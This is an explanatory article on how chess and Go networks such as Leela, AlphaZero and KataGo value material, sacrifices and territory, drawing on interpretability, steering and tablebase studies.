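The preferred move can change several times across the network's layers. In one puzzle, a knight sacrifice forces mate on the next move. The early layers mostly favour captures. At layer 9, a losing queen check leads with 49% probability, and at layer 12, a rook move leads with 52%. The knight sacrifice has 28% at layer 12 and 88% in the output.

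### Sacrifices that disappear from the output

The researchers tested the network on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the network found every one of the player's moves. The network's output solved 88.6%. Some of the rest were "forgotten" puzzles, which an earlier layer solved but the output did not. The published percentages imply about 450 of these, or two-fifths of the network's failures.

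Sacrifices made up 57% of the forgotten puzzles and 26% of the solved ones. A puzzle counted as a sacrifice if the player's material balance fell below its starting value at some point in the solution. The network forgot roughly 250 sacrifices and solved roughly 2,300, so it still plays about nine winning sacrifices for every one it forgets.

To study forgotten puzzles more closely, Sandmann and colleagues built a larger set of 8,648, using much the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to give each of the player's moves after the first a probability above 50% once the first had been played. Sacrifices made up 87.3% of this set, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 26% above, because selecting for difficult tactics probably raises the share of sacrifices by itself. The solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of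 the puzzles, but the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of them.

In one of these puzzles, Black wins by taking a piece on f1 with the queen, which gives check. White takes the queen, and Black's rook gives mate on d1. The network instead moves the queen back to c8, which loses.

| Layer | Probability of the queen sacrifice | Probability of the retreat to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
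| 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The high probability at layer 0 is not evidence of calculation, since two other queen captures, both of which lose, had 24% and 15% at the same layer. Almost all the solutions are forcing moves, so a layer that only favours captures and checks will sometimes pick the right move by luck. Layer 12 gives stronger evidence of calculation, because the two losing captures have fallen to about 3% and 2% while the winning one has risen to 88%.

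### Does the look-ahead still work?

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The network's output still gives the right move some probability on these puzzles, so they could measure how much each intervention reduced it. They counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if overwriting the third move's destination square reduced this probability more than 95% of the same interventions on random squares did. Look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could use for this test. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

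Those results show that the network represents the winning continuation, but not that the middle layers chose the right move because of it. To test that, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 connections. Cutting the single connection together with a similar one in layer 13, in a head that Cruz had identified, raised the figure to 44.4%.

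Look-ahead was therefore necessary for finding the right move in a substantial share of these puzzles. The true share could be higher, since the information may also pass through other pathways in the network. But in some of the remaining puzzles, the middle layers may have arrived at the right move through a simpler heuristic, such as a preference for checks.

The researchers attribute the override mainly to the last layer's feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. In some puzzles, the change begins earlier. The correct move ranked first at layer 13 in only 43.7% of the puzzles in the larger set, and in the queen sacrifice, its probability had already fallen from 88% to 31% by that layer.

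### The value head before and after the sacrifice

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the right move higher than the position after the network's chosen move. This doesn't show that only the policy head is at fault, because the value head is evaluating later positions, one of which already includes the first move of the sacrifice.

At the puzzle position itself, the value head usually misses the win too. Before the queen sacrifice, it gives Black a 96% chance of losing. After the queen takes on f1, it gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning. The averages show a similar but smaller change:

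| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Win probability before the solution | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Draw probability before the solution | 42.1% | 21.6% |
| Loss probability before the solution | 36.3% | 15.4% |
| Win probability after the first move of the solution | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The two heads share all 15 layers and differ only in the final calculations, so a change in the last shared layer can affect both.

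Sandmann and colleagues explain the low estimates with a relation called the Bellman equation. A position's value should equal the average value of the positions that can follow it, weighted by how likely each move is:

v(s) = Σ π(m) v(s after m),

where π(m) is the probability of move m, and all values are from the same player's point of view. On forgotten puzzles, applying this average to the win probability gives 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. The right move contributes 12.8 percentage points of the 23.0, because it has an average probability of 16.9% and leads to positions with a win probability of about 76%. If the policy head were more likely to play the sacrifice, the same calculation would give a higher value.

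This explains how the two heads agree, but it doesn't make the estimate correct. The value head learned from games played with search, and search nearly always finds the solution in these puzzles, so the expected result should be close to a win.

A winning sacrifice may add little to the value output until the player has begun it. This complicates the piece-removal test, because removing a knight may also change which move the policy head favours. If it does, the drop in the raw score may partly reflect that change rather than the knight's worth.

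### What training would have asked for

The policy head learns to copy the results of search, so it could have learned to avoid these sacrifices if search rejected them. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search used in Leela's training, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. The right move received 93.1% of the visits on average, and the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would have pushed the policy head towards the sacrifice, but they had most likely never come up in training.

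In normal use, search also corrects most of the errors. The table shows how often the engine plays the solution's first move with the normal policy output and with the one read from layer 13.

| Positions examined | Forgotten puzzles, normal output | Forgotten puzzles, layer 13 | Solved puzzles, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
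| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

On the solved puzzles, the normal output scores almost exactly 100% at every setting. The last layer therefore helps on solved puzzles and makes forgotten ones take more computation to solve. Some of this contrast arises because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the last layer's output was right.

Combining the forgotten and solved puzzles gives a fairer test. For each puzzle, the researchers calculated the policy part of the training loss, which is lower when the policy is closer to the search's choices. Between layer 13 and the output, this loss rises from 1.72 to 2.22 on forgotten puzzles and falls from 1.03 to 0.52 on solved ones. Averaged over all 32,249 puzzles, it falls from 1.21 to 0.98, so the change in the last layer is a net improvement even on these difficult tactics. The output also plays about 600 rating points better than layer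 13.

The last layer seems to apply something that usually helps but is sometimes wrong. Sandmann and colleagues propose that this is a preference for safety, learned from ordinary games and carried over to unusual positions.

### Measuring a preference for safety

To measure what each layer favours, they calculated how much a Stockfish 8 concept would change on average if the player chose a move according to that layer's policy:

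preference for c = Σ π(m) [c(s after m) − c(s)].

Here c(s) is the concept's score in the current position, and the sum runs over all legal moves. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the safety of the player's own king by 40 centipawns, while a king move raises it by 20. A layer that gives the sacrifice 30% and the king move 70% has a preference of 0.3 × (−40) + 0.7 × 20 = 2 for king safety. A later layer that gives the sacrifice only 5% and the king move 95% has a preference of 17.

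This measure tests whether a layer's preferred moves improve king safety, which a probe does not. The researchers applied it to 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, focusing on the king safety and threat scores for both the player and the opponent. The early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats or exposed the opponent's king. The later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

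This shift coincides with a large improvement in playing strength, so it could partly reflect learning to avoid blunders, since moves that ignore an enemy threat are often bad. The measurement alone can't show whether the late layers are too cautious or whether caution causes the forgotten puzzles.

### Steering the network away from safety

To test for a cause, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations and checked whether the network solved more puzzles. At a chosen layer, they replaced each square's activations h with

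h′ = h + αHg.

The vector g has length 1 and points in the direction that most increases the full network's preference for a concept. The researchers averaged this direction over 10,000 ordinary positions, none of them puzzles. H is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength of the change. A negative α steers the network away from the concept. The researchers added the same vector to all 64 squares in every position.

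The best strength was chosen on a random half of the 10,000 puzzles and the solve rate was measured on the other half, so that no setting was tested on the puzzles used to choose it. This was repeated 200 times. Reducing the emphasis on the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best, raising the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%.

With α fixed at −0.5, the steered network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate, larger set of forgotten puzzles, excluding the few also in the first set. Because α was not chosen using that larger set, this is good evidence that the effect carries over to new forgotten puzzles.

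A value of −0.5 is a substantial change, since the added vector is half as long as a typical set of activations. The researchers therefore also tried 50 random vectors, choosing the strength for each in the same way. Steering with the safety concepts did substantially better than steering with the random vectors, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the improvement.

Steering also worked in early layers. Increasing the emphasis on the opponent's exposed king at layer 2 gave a solve rate of 92.1%, although the network failed to solve 186 puzzles it had previously solved. For the forgotten puzzles that this steering recovered, about three-quarters of the improvement appeared only in the last layer. The early change therefore worked mainly by weakening the later override, which supports the researchers' account.

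However, steering also solved puzzles that no layer had solved. In the set of 10,000, it solved 34.4% of these, along with 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles. By my calculation, that is about 240 and 280 puzzles respectively, so nearly half of the gain came from puzzles with no earlier solution to recover. A more aggressive network may solve more puzzles simply because puzzles tend to have aggressive solutions.

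A related concern is that a concept might just be a label for captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves. Concepts that better identified one of these move types tended to steer the network better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles at layer 13. But all four safety concepts worked better than this relationship predicts, although the player's own king safety did so only slightly and helped only in the last layers.

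### Safety or material?

If the network rejects these sacrifices because they give up material, steering against the material concept might recover them. Sandmann and colleagues plot the results for material and mobility but discuss them only together with the other non-safety concepts. Concepts in that group also improved on the random vectors, but their effects were smaller and less consistent. When the researchers selected the best combination of concept, layer and strength in each of the 200 splits, it always used a safety concept.

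Material may still be important to the override. The material score measures the position after only one move, when the sacrificed piece may not have been captured yet. In the queen sacrifice, Black first captures a piece on f1, gaining at least three points, and loses the queen only on White's reply. The one-move material score therefore shows a gain.

The danger to the queen is more likely to appear in the threats score, which includes pieces that the opponent can capture. Reducing the weight the network gives to enemy threats may therefore make it more likely to leave a piece where it can be taken. Sandmann and colleagues count preserving material and avoiding sacrifices as part of safe play. One could separate the two by calculating the material score after the opponent's best reply and then repeating the steering experiment.

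The success of a single steering vector also suggests that part of the network's caution is similar across positions. Suppose the policy head's score for a sacrifice is the strength of the calculated attack minus a fixed penalty of 2, and a quiet move scores 0. The network plays the sacrifice when the attack is worth 3 but not when it is worth 1. Removing the penalty would make the network play the second sacrifice too, but also some unsound ones.

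This fixed penalty would influence the choice of move regardless of context, but we could not infer from it whether the value head gives a knight the same worth in every position. The researchers also have not identified such a penalty inside the network. They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of various sizes, but ran the steering experiments on only one network. Their safety concepts come from Stockfish's formulas, which may not match how the network judges danger.

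## How do the networks value material that cannot change the result?

Leela's networks sometimes reject a winning sacrifice, but Leela has also given pieces away for nothing in games it was already winning. An extra piece hardly matters in such a game, because the side that has it would win without it. It also makes no difference in some drawn positions, where even a huge material lead isn't enough to win. A value head that had learned to predict results perfectly would give the same value with or without the extra piece in either case.

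### Pieces given away in won games

Oliver Brausch, who wrote the chess program OliThink, posted an example from a game between Leela and Stockfish 11 in the TalkChess thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2018–2020). By move 123, Stockfish had only its king left, while Leela had a knight and a pawn two squares from promotion. Leela promoted the pawn to a rook instead of a queen. At move 143 it moved the rook that was protecting the knight, and Stockfish's king took the knight.

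Under the 50-move rule, a game is a draw if each side makes 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Stockfish's output at move 143 showed that Leela could force mate within 19 moves, but Leela took 49. Brausch reported that this was typical, and that Leela played well only when the rule was about to turn its win into a draw.

The ceiling on v can explain this careless play. Suppose a knight always adds 0.45 to the raw score. In a level game, it raises v from 0 to 0.42. If the side already has a raw score of about 2.55, the knight raises v only from 0.988 to 0.995, about a sixtieth of the increase in the level game.

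The search works with v, so such a small difference can fail to affect the choice of move. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest

Q + C·P·√N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is its policy probability, N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of visits to the move. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* gives C a starting value of 1.75.

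Suppose there are two moves, and the policy head gives 55% to the one that loses the knight and 45% to the one that keeps it. After 800 visits in the won game, the move that loses the knight has about 417 visits and the other has about 383, so Leela gives the knight away. With the same probabilities in the level game, the move that keeps the knight gets about 740 visits.

The scores that Leela displays can hide how small these differences are. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) gives the formula for converting the search value q into hundredths of a pawn:

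90 × tan(1.5637541897 × q).

Leela's formula converts a value of 0.988 into a displayed lead of 35 pawns, and 0.995 into a lead of 61. In Brausch's game, Leela's displayed lead rose from 41 to 70 pawns after it lost the knight. Under this formula, the value would have risen only from about 0.991 to 0.996, but the game used an earlier version of Leela with a different formula.

Removing tanh would do little to make Leela keep the knight. Training gives every win a target of +1, however long the game takes and however many pieces are left. A perfect value head would therefore output +1 both before and after Leela loses the knight.

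A network that gives pieces away in won games may therefore assign each piece a fixed value, or it may have learned that a knight adds nothing when a rook is enough to win. The raw score could in principle distinguish these explanations, but near the ceiling it is very sensitive to small errors in v. Around v = 0.995, an error of 0.002 changes the raw score by about 0.2, nearly half of the knight's assumed value.

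Some of the giveaways happened instead because Leela used endgame tablebases, which store the exact result of every position with only a few pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) explains that Leela might estimate a 99% chance of winning with seven pieces on the board, counting both sides and the kings. Leela would then give up material to reach a six-piece position that the tablebase listed as won, because that raised the estimate to 100%.

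Leela could look up positions in the tablebase only immediately after a capture or a pawn move, so after that it had to find the win without help. Sometimes it failed and drew or even lost. In this case, the gain from the tablebase's certainty was larger than the knight's value of 0.007.

The search may also be partly responsible. A post in the same TalkChess thread says that a version of the program Komodo that used Monte Carlo tree search played winning endgames in a similar way, and that its developers blamed the combination of search and tablebases.

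### The moves-left head

In May 2020, the Leela project added support for the moves-left head, the output that predicts how many moves remain in the game. The developers hoped it would make the search choose shorter wins and reduce "shuffling", or moving pieces around without making progress. They also hoped that using it in training games would teach the networks to shuffle less even when the search didn't use it.

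The moves-left head doesn't change v. Instead, the search adds a small bonus to moves that lead to a shorter win or a longer loss. The settings that Leela Chess Zero documents imply roughly

bonus = (slope × moves saved, up to a maximum) × (1.65|Q| − 0.65Q²).

The second factor is close to 1 when Q is close to 1. The default maximum is 0.03, and the bonus applies only when Q is above 0.80 or below −0.80.

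For one championship final, Leela Chess Zero lists a slope of 0.0088 and a maximum of 0.1. With these settings, a move that makes a won game three moves longer loses about 0.026. If giving away the knight has this effect, the penalty is nearly four times the 0.007 that the knight adds to v, so the search favours keeping the knight much more strongly than it would from v alone. But the bonus depends on the length of the game, so it favours giving up the knight if that leads to a faster mate.

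The bonus was inactive by default at first because, according to Leela Chess Zero's *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.26.0-rc1*, Q had to exceed 1.0, which it never can. A later version lowered the threshold to 0, and version 0.30 raised it to 0.8 and made the bonus phase in gradually. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) recommends 0.9 or 0.95 with extreme Contempt settings, probably because Contempt can push Q above 0.8 in games that are far from won.

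The project's release notes don't quantify how much the moves-left head helped. A user in the TalkChess thread *Lc0 Game Length* writes that the head doesn't seem to make Leela stronger but tends to reduce its "trolling" in endgames. Both observations are plausible, since the bonus mostly changes how Leela wins games it would have won anyway.

### Fortresses and the Penrose position

A drawn position with extra material is a harder test for a value head, because an error there can be large. One example is a king, bishop and pawn against a lone king, with the pawn on the leftmost column, the a-file. The pawn promotes on a light square, so if the bishop moves on dark squares and the enemy king reaches that corner, nothing can drive it out. The game is then a draw despite a four-point lead in material.

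A fortress is a defensive set-up that the side with more material can't break. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested AlphaZero on 53 positions, mostly fortresses and other blocked positions. One is a puzzle by Roger Penrose in which Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns against White's four pawns. Black is 29 points ahead, but the queen and rooks are stuck behind pawns and all three bishops move on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares. White also has two moves that capture a rook, but both lose because they open the position.

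AlphaZero passed a position if its search value was close enough to the correct result after a million simulations. It passed only 3.64% of the positions. Zahavy and colleagues then started some of its training games from these positions, without giving it the correct results.

| How AlphaZero trained | Positions judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary games against itself | 3.64% |
| Some games started from the test positions | 96.23% |
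| Some games started from a random part of the set, tested on the rest | 88.24% |
| Some games started from one Penrose puzzle, tested on the other | 11.76% |

These networks had a shorter training run than the full AlphaZero, but the comparison shows that the same design can learn to judge blocked positions. Blocked positions are rare in ordinary games, and some of the test positions have more bishops than a real game would allow. The 88% is weaker evidence than it appears, because 29 of the 53 positions are versions of two Penrose puzzles, so a random split puts very similar positions in both parts. AlphaZero mostly failed when tested on transferring what it had learned from one puzzle to the other.

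The researchers also trained one network to act as a team of different players. In the smaller training setup, choosing among the players solved only 2.94 percentage points more of the set than the main player did alone. Training on the positions helped far more than having different players.

The original network's errors don't clearly come from counting material. Zahavy and colleagues report that it predicted a win in the Penrose position before search and a loss after. If both predictions are for White, the value head favoured a side 29 points behind, which fixed piece values could hardly explain. But it is unclear from the article whether both predictions are from the same player's point of view.

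The retrained network provides more evidence about context-free value. In the drawn versions of this puzzle where White has only its king and four pawns, Black has between one and seven bishops and leads by 19 to 41 points. If each point always took 0.2 from White's raw score, that score would fall by 3.8 in one version and 8.2 in another, and no fixed bonus for the fortress could offset both. A network that evaluates all these versions as draws must therefore give the extra bishops almost no value in this context, although it may have memorised the positions instead of learning a general rule. The reported scores also come after search, so they don't measure the value head alone.

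### How Stockfish responds to extra pieces

Zahavy and colleagues also describe how a web version of Stockfish, running below full strength, evaluated versions of the Penrose position. All the positions below are draws, and White has the same four pawns in each. The last two columns give Black's material lead at textbook piece values and Stockfish's evaluation.

| Black's major pieces | Bishops | Extra pawns | Black's lead | Stockfish |
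|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen and two rooks | 1 | 0 | 23 | Correct |
| Queen and two rooks | 1 | 3 | 26 | Correct |
| Queen and two rooks | 1 | 4 | 27 | Wrong |
| Queen and two rooks | 2 | 0 | 26 | Wrong |
| Three rooks | 1 | 0 | 19 | Correct |
| Three rooks | 2 | 0 | 22 | Wrong |
| Three rooks | 3 | 0 | 25 | Wrong |

The number of bishops fits these results better than the researchers' suggestion that chess programs misjudge positions once the material lead passes some threshold. Stockfish is right with a lead of 26 and wrong with a lead of 22, which doesn't fit a single threshold. A second bishop adds material, but it also gives Black many more moves, so the search has to check more lines before it can establish that none of them works.

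Material still seems to influence which side Stockfish evaluates as better. In another version, White has nine light-squared bishops and a material lead. The position is still a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White.

Leela has had similar problems. According to Zahavy and colleagues, Grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several Leela networks in 2021 on fortresses he had altered by adding or removing pieces. Even after a million simulations, the best network did not solve them all. It often failed to explore the right move, and sometimes found it but still misjudged the result. These tests all date from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show whether the Leela and Stockfish networks of 2025 and 2026 make the same errors.

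### Exact results from endgame tablebases

Fortress puzzles are a small and unusual sample, whereas tablebases give the correct result for millions of positions. At the University of Alberta, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on more than 20 million positions with three or four pieces, counting the kings. A move was a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They compared a strong network with one from early in training, and used each with and without search. Adding up their counts gives these error rates:

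| Network | No search | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The strong network did worst in drawn positions with a queen against a rook. Without search it made a mistake in 2% of them, compared with 0.15% of the won positions in the same endgame. With 400 simulations, the rate in the drawn positions fell to 0.03%, and with 1,600 to about 0.001%.

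In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller extended the comparison to Stockfish 15.1 and to a 1% sample of some five-piece endgames. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. The researchers set Stockfish to a rating of 2850, which may account for some of its mistakes.

This table shows the error rates without search in drawn positions where White has more material. The third column gives draws as a share of all won and drawn positions in each endgame.

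| White's pieces besides the king | Black's | Share drawn | Stockfish's mistakes | Leela's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Rook | 5% | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Queen | Bishop | 24% | 0.38% | 0.24% |
| Queen | Pawn | 14% | 1.47% | 0.94% |
| Rook | Pawn | 26% | 4.12% | 3.14% |
| Bishop and knight | Pawn | 25% | 7.5% | 3.55% |
| Queen and rook | Pawn | 3% | 0.54% | 3.44% |

Sadmine and colleagues also tried a search of 400 positions on four sets, including the drawn positions with a queen against a rook. Both programs made far fewer mistakes, and Leela still made fewer than the other program.

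The error rates don't rise steadily with White's lead, but they are a poor measure of how the networks value material, because the only possible mistake in a drawn position is a move that loses. A program could evaluate White's extra queen as winning in every one of these positions and still make no mistakes. Neither program made a mistake in the 52,234 positions with a king and bishop against a lone king, where every legal move is correct because neither side can lose.

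The same measure does not detect pieces given away in won games. Leela still had a winning position after it let Stockfish take its knight at move 143, so the move would count as correct. Haque and colleagues leave two of the missing measurements to future work: the accuracy of the value head, and how often Leela keeps a winning position but delays the win until the 50-move rule applies.

The rarity of draws could explain some of the mistakes. Draws are unusual with a queen against a rook, and with a queen and rook against a pawn, and Leela's error rate is high in both endgames. But the rate is also above 3% in two endgames where about a quarter of the positions are draws. Tablebase frequencies also don't show how often Leela saw a position in training.

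Without search, Leela's policy head missed the win more often when it had an extra rook, in 1.14% of won positions with a queen and rook against a pawn, compared with 0.82% with only a queen against a pawn. The extra rook may make an accidental stalemate more likely. Leela may also have trained on few such positions, since a training game can end by resignation long before one arises.

Haque and colleagues report the value head's output in a few positions, chosen because the errors were interesting. In one position, two king moves win and a third draws. The value head gave 0.91 to the position after the drawing move, and 0.85 and 0.39 to the positions after the winning ones. The search still chose the drawing move after 1,600 simulations and switched to a winning move only at about 12,000. The value head can be badly wrong about a draw even with four or fewer pieces on the board, but this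 example doesn't show whether material caused the error.

The bishop and pawn endgame would be a cleaner test, though neither study reports results for it. Moving the bishop one square sideways changes the colour of the squares it controls, which can turn a draw into a win without changing the material. If the value head rates both positions about equally, its output does not reflect how the bishop's square colour affects the result.

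## What plays the part of material and mobility in Go networks?

Counting stones is a poor guide to who is winning at Go. All stones are alike, and the players take turns adding one, so their totals stay almost equal until a player captures some. No published Go study seems to have repeated the chess value regressions. Other evidence comes from probes, attacks on strong programs, and KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns to predict both the winner and the score.

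### Stones, territory, liberties and influence

Captured stones are the closest thing in Go to lost material. If White captures ten black stones and keeps the space, Black loses ten points and White gains ten, because occupied and surrounded points both count. But stones have no standard value, so three stones that separate two enemy groups can matter more than ten in a settled corner.

Territory also resembles material, since both players try to collect it, but it is much closer to the result. A chess player can win with fewer pieces, whereas a Go game ends with

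margin = Black's points − White's points − komi,

where komi is White's compensation for moving second, typically 7.5 points. Black wins if the margin is positive and White wins if it is negative. Before the end, though, territory is only a forecast, because the opponent may still invade it.

Literal mobility is of little use in Go because both players can move to almost any empty point. Liberties, the empty points next to a group, measure how close the group is to capture, so they resemble king safety as much as mobility. The number of liberties can also differ from the number of moves needed to capture the group. David Wu, who developed KataGo, gives an example in a comment on Du's (2023) *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*. A group has two liberties, but the opponent can't safely fill one of them without a preparatory move elsewhere, so capturing the group takes three moves. Wu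 would count three "fighting liberties". A single group could have four fighting liberties against one neighbouring group and six against another.

An eye is an empty space that a group surrounds. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both and can fill only one at a time. Wu points out that two eyes keep a group alive almost regardless of what is around it, while the effect of liberties depends on the surroundings. The group's importance to the result still varies.

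Influence is the effect of strong stones on the empty areas around them. *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* (2011) models it as a field and argues that it is a basic part of the game, not a human invention. A player may give up a struggling group to gain influence, which is Go's version of a sacrifice. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues count this choice among the game's main challenges. Influence has no agreed formula, so researchers can't simply probe for it as they did for Stockfish's mobility score.

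### What researchers have found inside Go networks

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, made up for the lack of formulas by using people's comments on positions. They collected 10,000 games with comments by volunteer reviewers and used the 9,524 games played on full-size boards, with 458,182 comments in total. They trained linear probes to predict whether a comment would contain a given Go term, such as "wall" or "eye". For four patterns (cuts, eyes, ladders and walls), they also wrote rules that check the board directly. They defined a wall, for example, as four stones of one colour in a row.

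The two probed networks both choose moves. One was trained to imitate human players, and the other, ELF OpenGo, was trained by self-play. Each score below is the probability that a probe ranks a random position with the feature above a random position without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the probe predicts | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns identified by rules, average | 0.96 | 0.98 |
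| Go terms in comments, average | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Ko" (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Wall" | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| "Atari" (a threat to capture next move) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "Eye" | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The patterns were easiest to decode from early layers, and the terms from the comments were easiest to decode from late ones. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that the comments describe more abstract ideas than their pattern rules do. This may be because reviewers rarely mention an eye that both players can see, so a comment about an eye may mean that it matters in this position. The early layers would then represent the eye, and the later ones something about its importance.

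This interpretation is uncertain because the comments are noisy. The ordinary word "opponents", which the researchers included as a control, scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms. A probe may therefore pick up the kind of position in which reviewers tend to use a word. The study also examined move choice, not the value output, and the researchers did not try to write rules for influence.

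Wu trained a small network only to predict the next move in human games, without giving it the winner or the score. Some of its activations still looked to him like a map of who would own each part of the board, so a network can apparently develop a concept of territory without being rewarded for holding territory.

Du studied ladders in Leela Zero, a Go program whose network receives the positions of the stones but no liberty counts. In a ladder, the attacker threatens capture with every move, and the defender keeps extending the group in a staircase across the board. The attacker captures the group if the ladder reaches the edge, but the group escapes if the defender already has a stone in the right place along the path. That stone, perhaps fifteen intersections away, can be worth as much as the whole group or very little, depending on the position.

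Du changed activations, measured the effect on the network's moves, and found that one channel (one activation for each point on the board) was overwhelmingly important for detecting such stones. This channel appears about as early as the network's design allows, since information has to travel across the board layer by layer. Unlike a probe, Du's experiment shows that the network uses this information to choose its moves.

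### What KataGo receives and what it learns

KataGo's input contains more Go-specific information than Leela Zero's. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), it marks stones whose groups have one, two or three liberties, stones that a ladder would capture, and moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. Finding these features in KataGo's activations would therefore prove little about what the network had learned.

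The network also has extra outputs that predict the final margin and the owner of each point at the end of the game. For ownership, training adds the term

−(1.5/b²) Σ o(l, p) log ô(l, p),

where b is the width of the board and the sum runs over every point l and both players p. The target o is 1 if the player ends up owning the point, 0.5 if the players share it and 0 otherwise, and ô is the network's prediction.

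Wu trained shorter runs with parts of the method removed. Without the ownership and score outputs, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same rating. Without the Go-specific inputs and two small adjustments to how it passes, it needed about 1.55 times as much. Wu explains the benefit of the outputs with the example of a game lost by misjudging one part of the board, which can be identified from the ownership target but not from the result alone.

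Chess has no exact equivalent, because the pieces left at the end don't add up to the result. In Go, the points do:

expected margin = Σ (chance Black owns l − chance White owns l) − komi.

This is true even if the outcomes in different areas depend on one another, because averages always add. The chance of winning doesn't add up this way. Suppose the final margin follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. In a level game, one more expected point raises the winning chance from 50% to 54%, which lifts v from 0 to 0.08 and the raw score, atanh(v), by the same amount. Near the end, when the standard deviation might be only 1 point, the same extra point raises the winning chance to 84%. That lifts v to 0.68 and the raw score to atanh(0.68) = 0.83, about ten times the earlier rise, although the expected margin still grows by only one point.

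KataGo's margin output would be useful for a Go version of the piece-removal test. It is in points and doesn't level off at +1, so researchers could remove a stone in different surroundings and compare the changes directly. KataGo also trains on some handicap games and on games with deliberately odd moves, so removing a stone may distort its evaluations less than removing bishops distorted Leela's.

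In the closest published experiment, Cerioli and colleagues instead added a stone for the player to move on a random empty point and recorded how KataGo's ownership predictions changed. For each pair of groups, or of a group and a contested area, they multiplied the two changes and averaged the products over many random stones. A large average means the same moves tend to affect both places. They combined these averages, weighted by distance and other factors, into a single number for the board, which they call tension. Tension rises during the opening, peaks in the middle of the game and falls as groups become settled. It is largely independent of who is ahead.

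KataGo's forecasts for different parts of the board are therefore often connected. But this doesn't show that a stone's value depends on context, since one stone could add a fixed amount in two places at once. To find out, one would have to add two stones, A and B, separately and together, and calculate

m(A and B) − m(A) − m(B) + m(neither),

where m is the predicted margin. If the result isn't zero, the effect of one stone depends on whether the other is there. The ownership maps also came from short searches, so a new version of the experiment should use the network's outputs alone.

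### Points given up when ahead

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, became known for giving up points when it was ahead. Like AlphaZero, it was trained on the result of each game and not the margin, so a bigger win earned no extra reward. Giving up points can make a win safer, for example by ending a complicated fight. When the win is already safe, it may achieve nothing, as when Leela let Stockfish take its knight.

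KataGo is different because its search rewards points directly. Wu wanted it to be more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap, so he made the search maximise

sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

Here x is the final margin from the player's point of view, and b is again the width of the board. The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rewards a margin better than x₀, the margin the network predicts at the start of the search. In KataGo's main training run, c was 0.5 for the first two days and 0.4 afterward.

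Suppose KataGo expects to win by 20 points and has two moves to choose from. The safe move always wins by 10. The risky one wins by 20 in 97% of cases and loses by 20 in the other 3%. With c at 0.4 on a full-size board, the moves compare as follows:

| | Safe move | Risky move |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 100% | 97% |
| Average win/loss term | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Average points term | −0.12 | −0.01 |
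| **Total** | **0.88** | **0.93** |

In this example, KataGo plays the risky move to keep ten points, as long as the chance of losing is no more than about 5%. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning plays the safe move. KataGo's reward for points levels off for very large gains, which limits the incentive to gamble on them.

The reward for points affects the search, but the value head still learns to predict who wins. The policy head learns from the search, so it can pick up the preference for points. The reward can affect the value head only indirectly, through training games played by a program that plays to keep its lead. KataGo's preference for points is therefore not evidence that its value output is higher for territory beyond what territory adds to the chance of winning.

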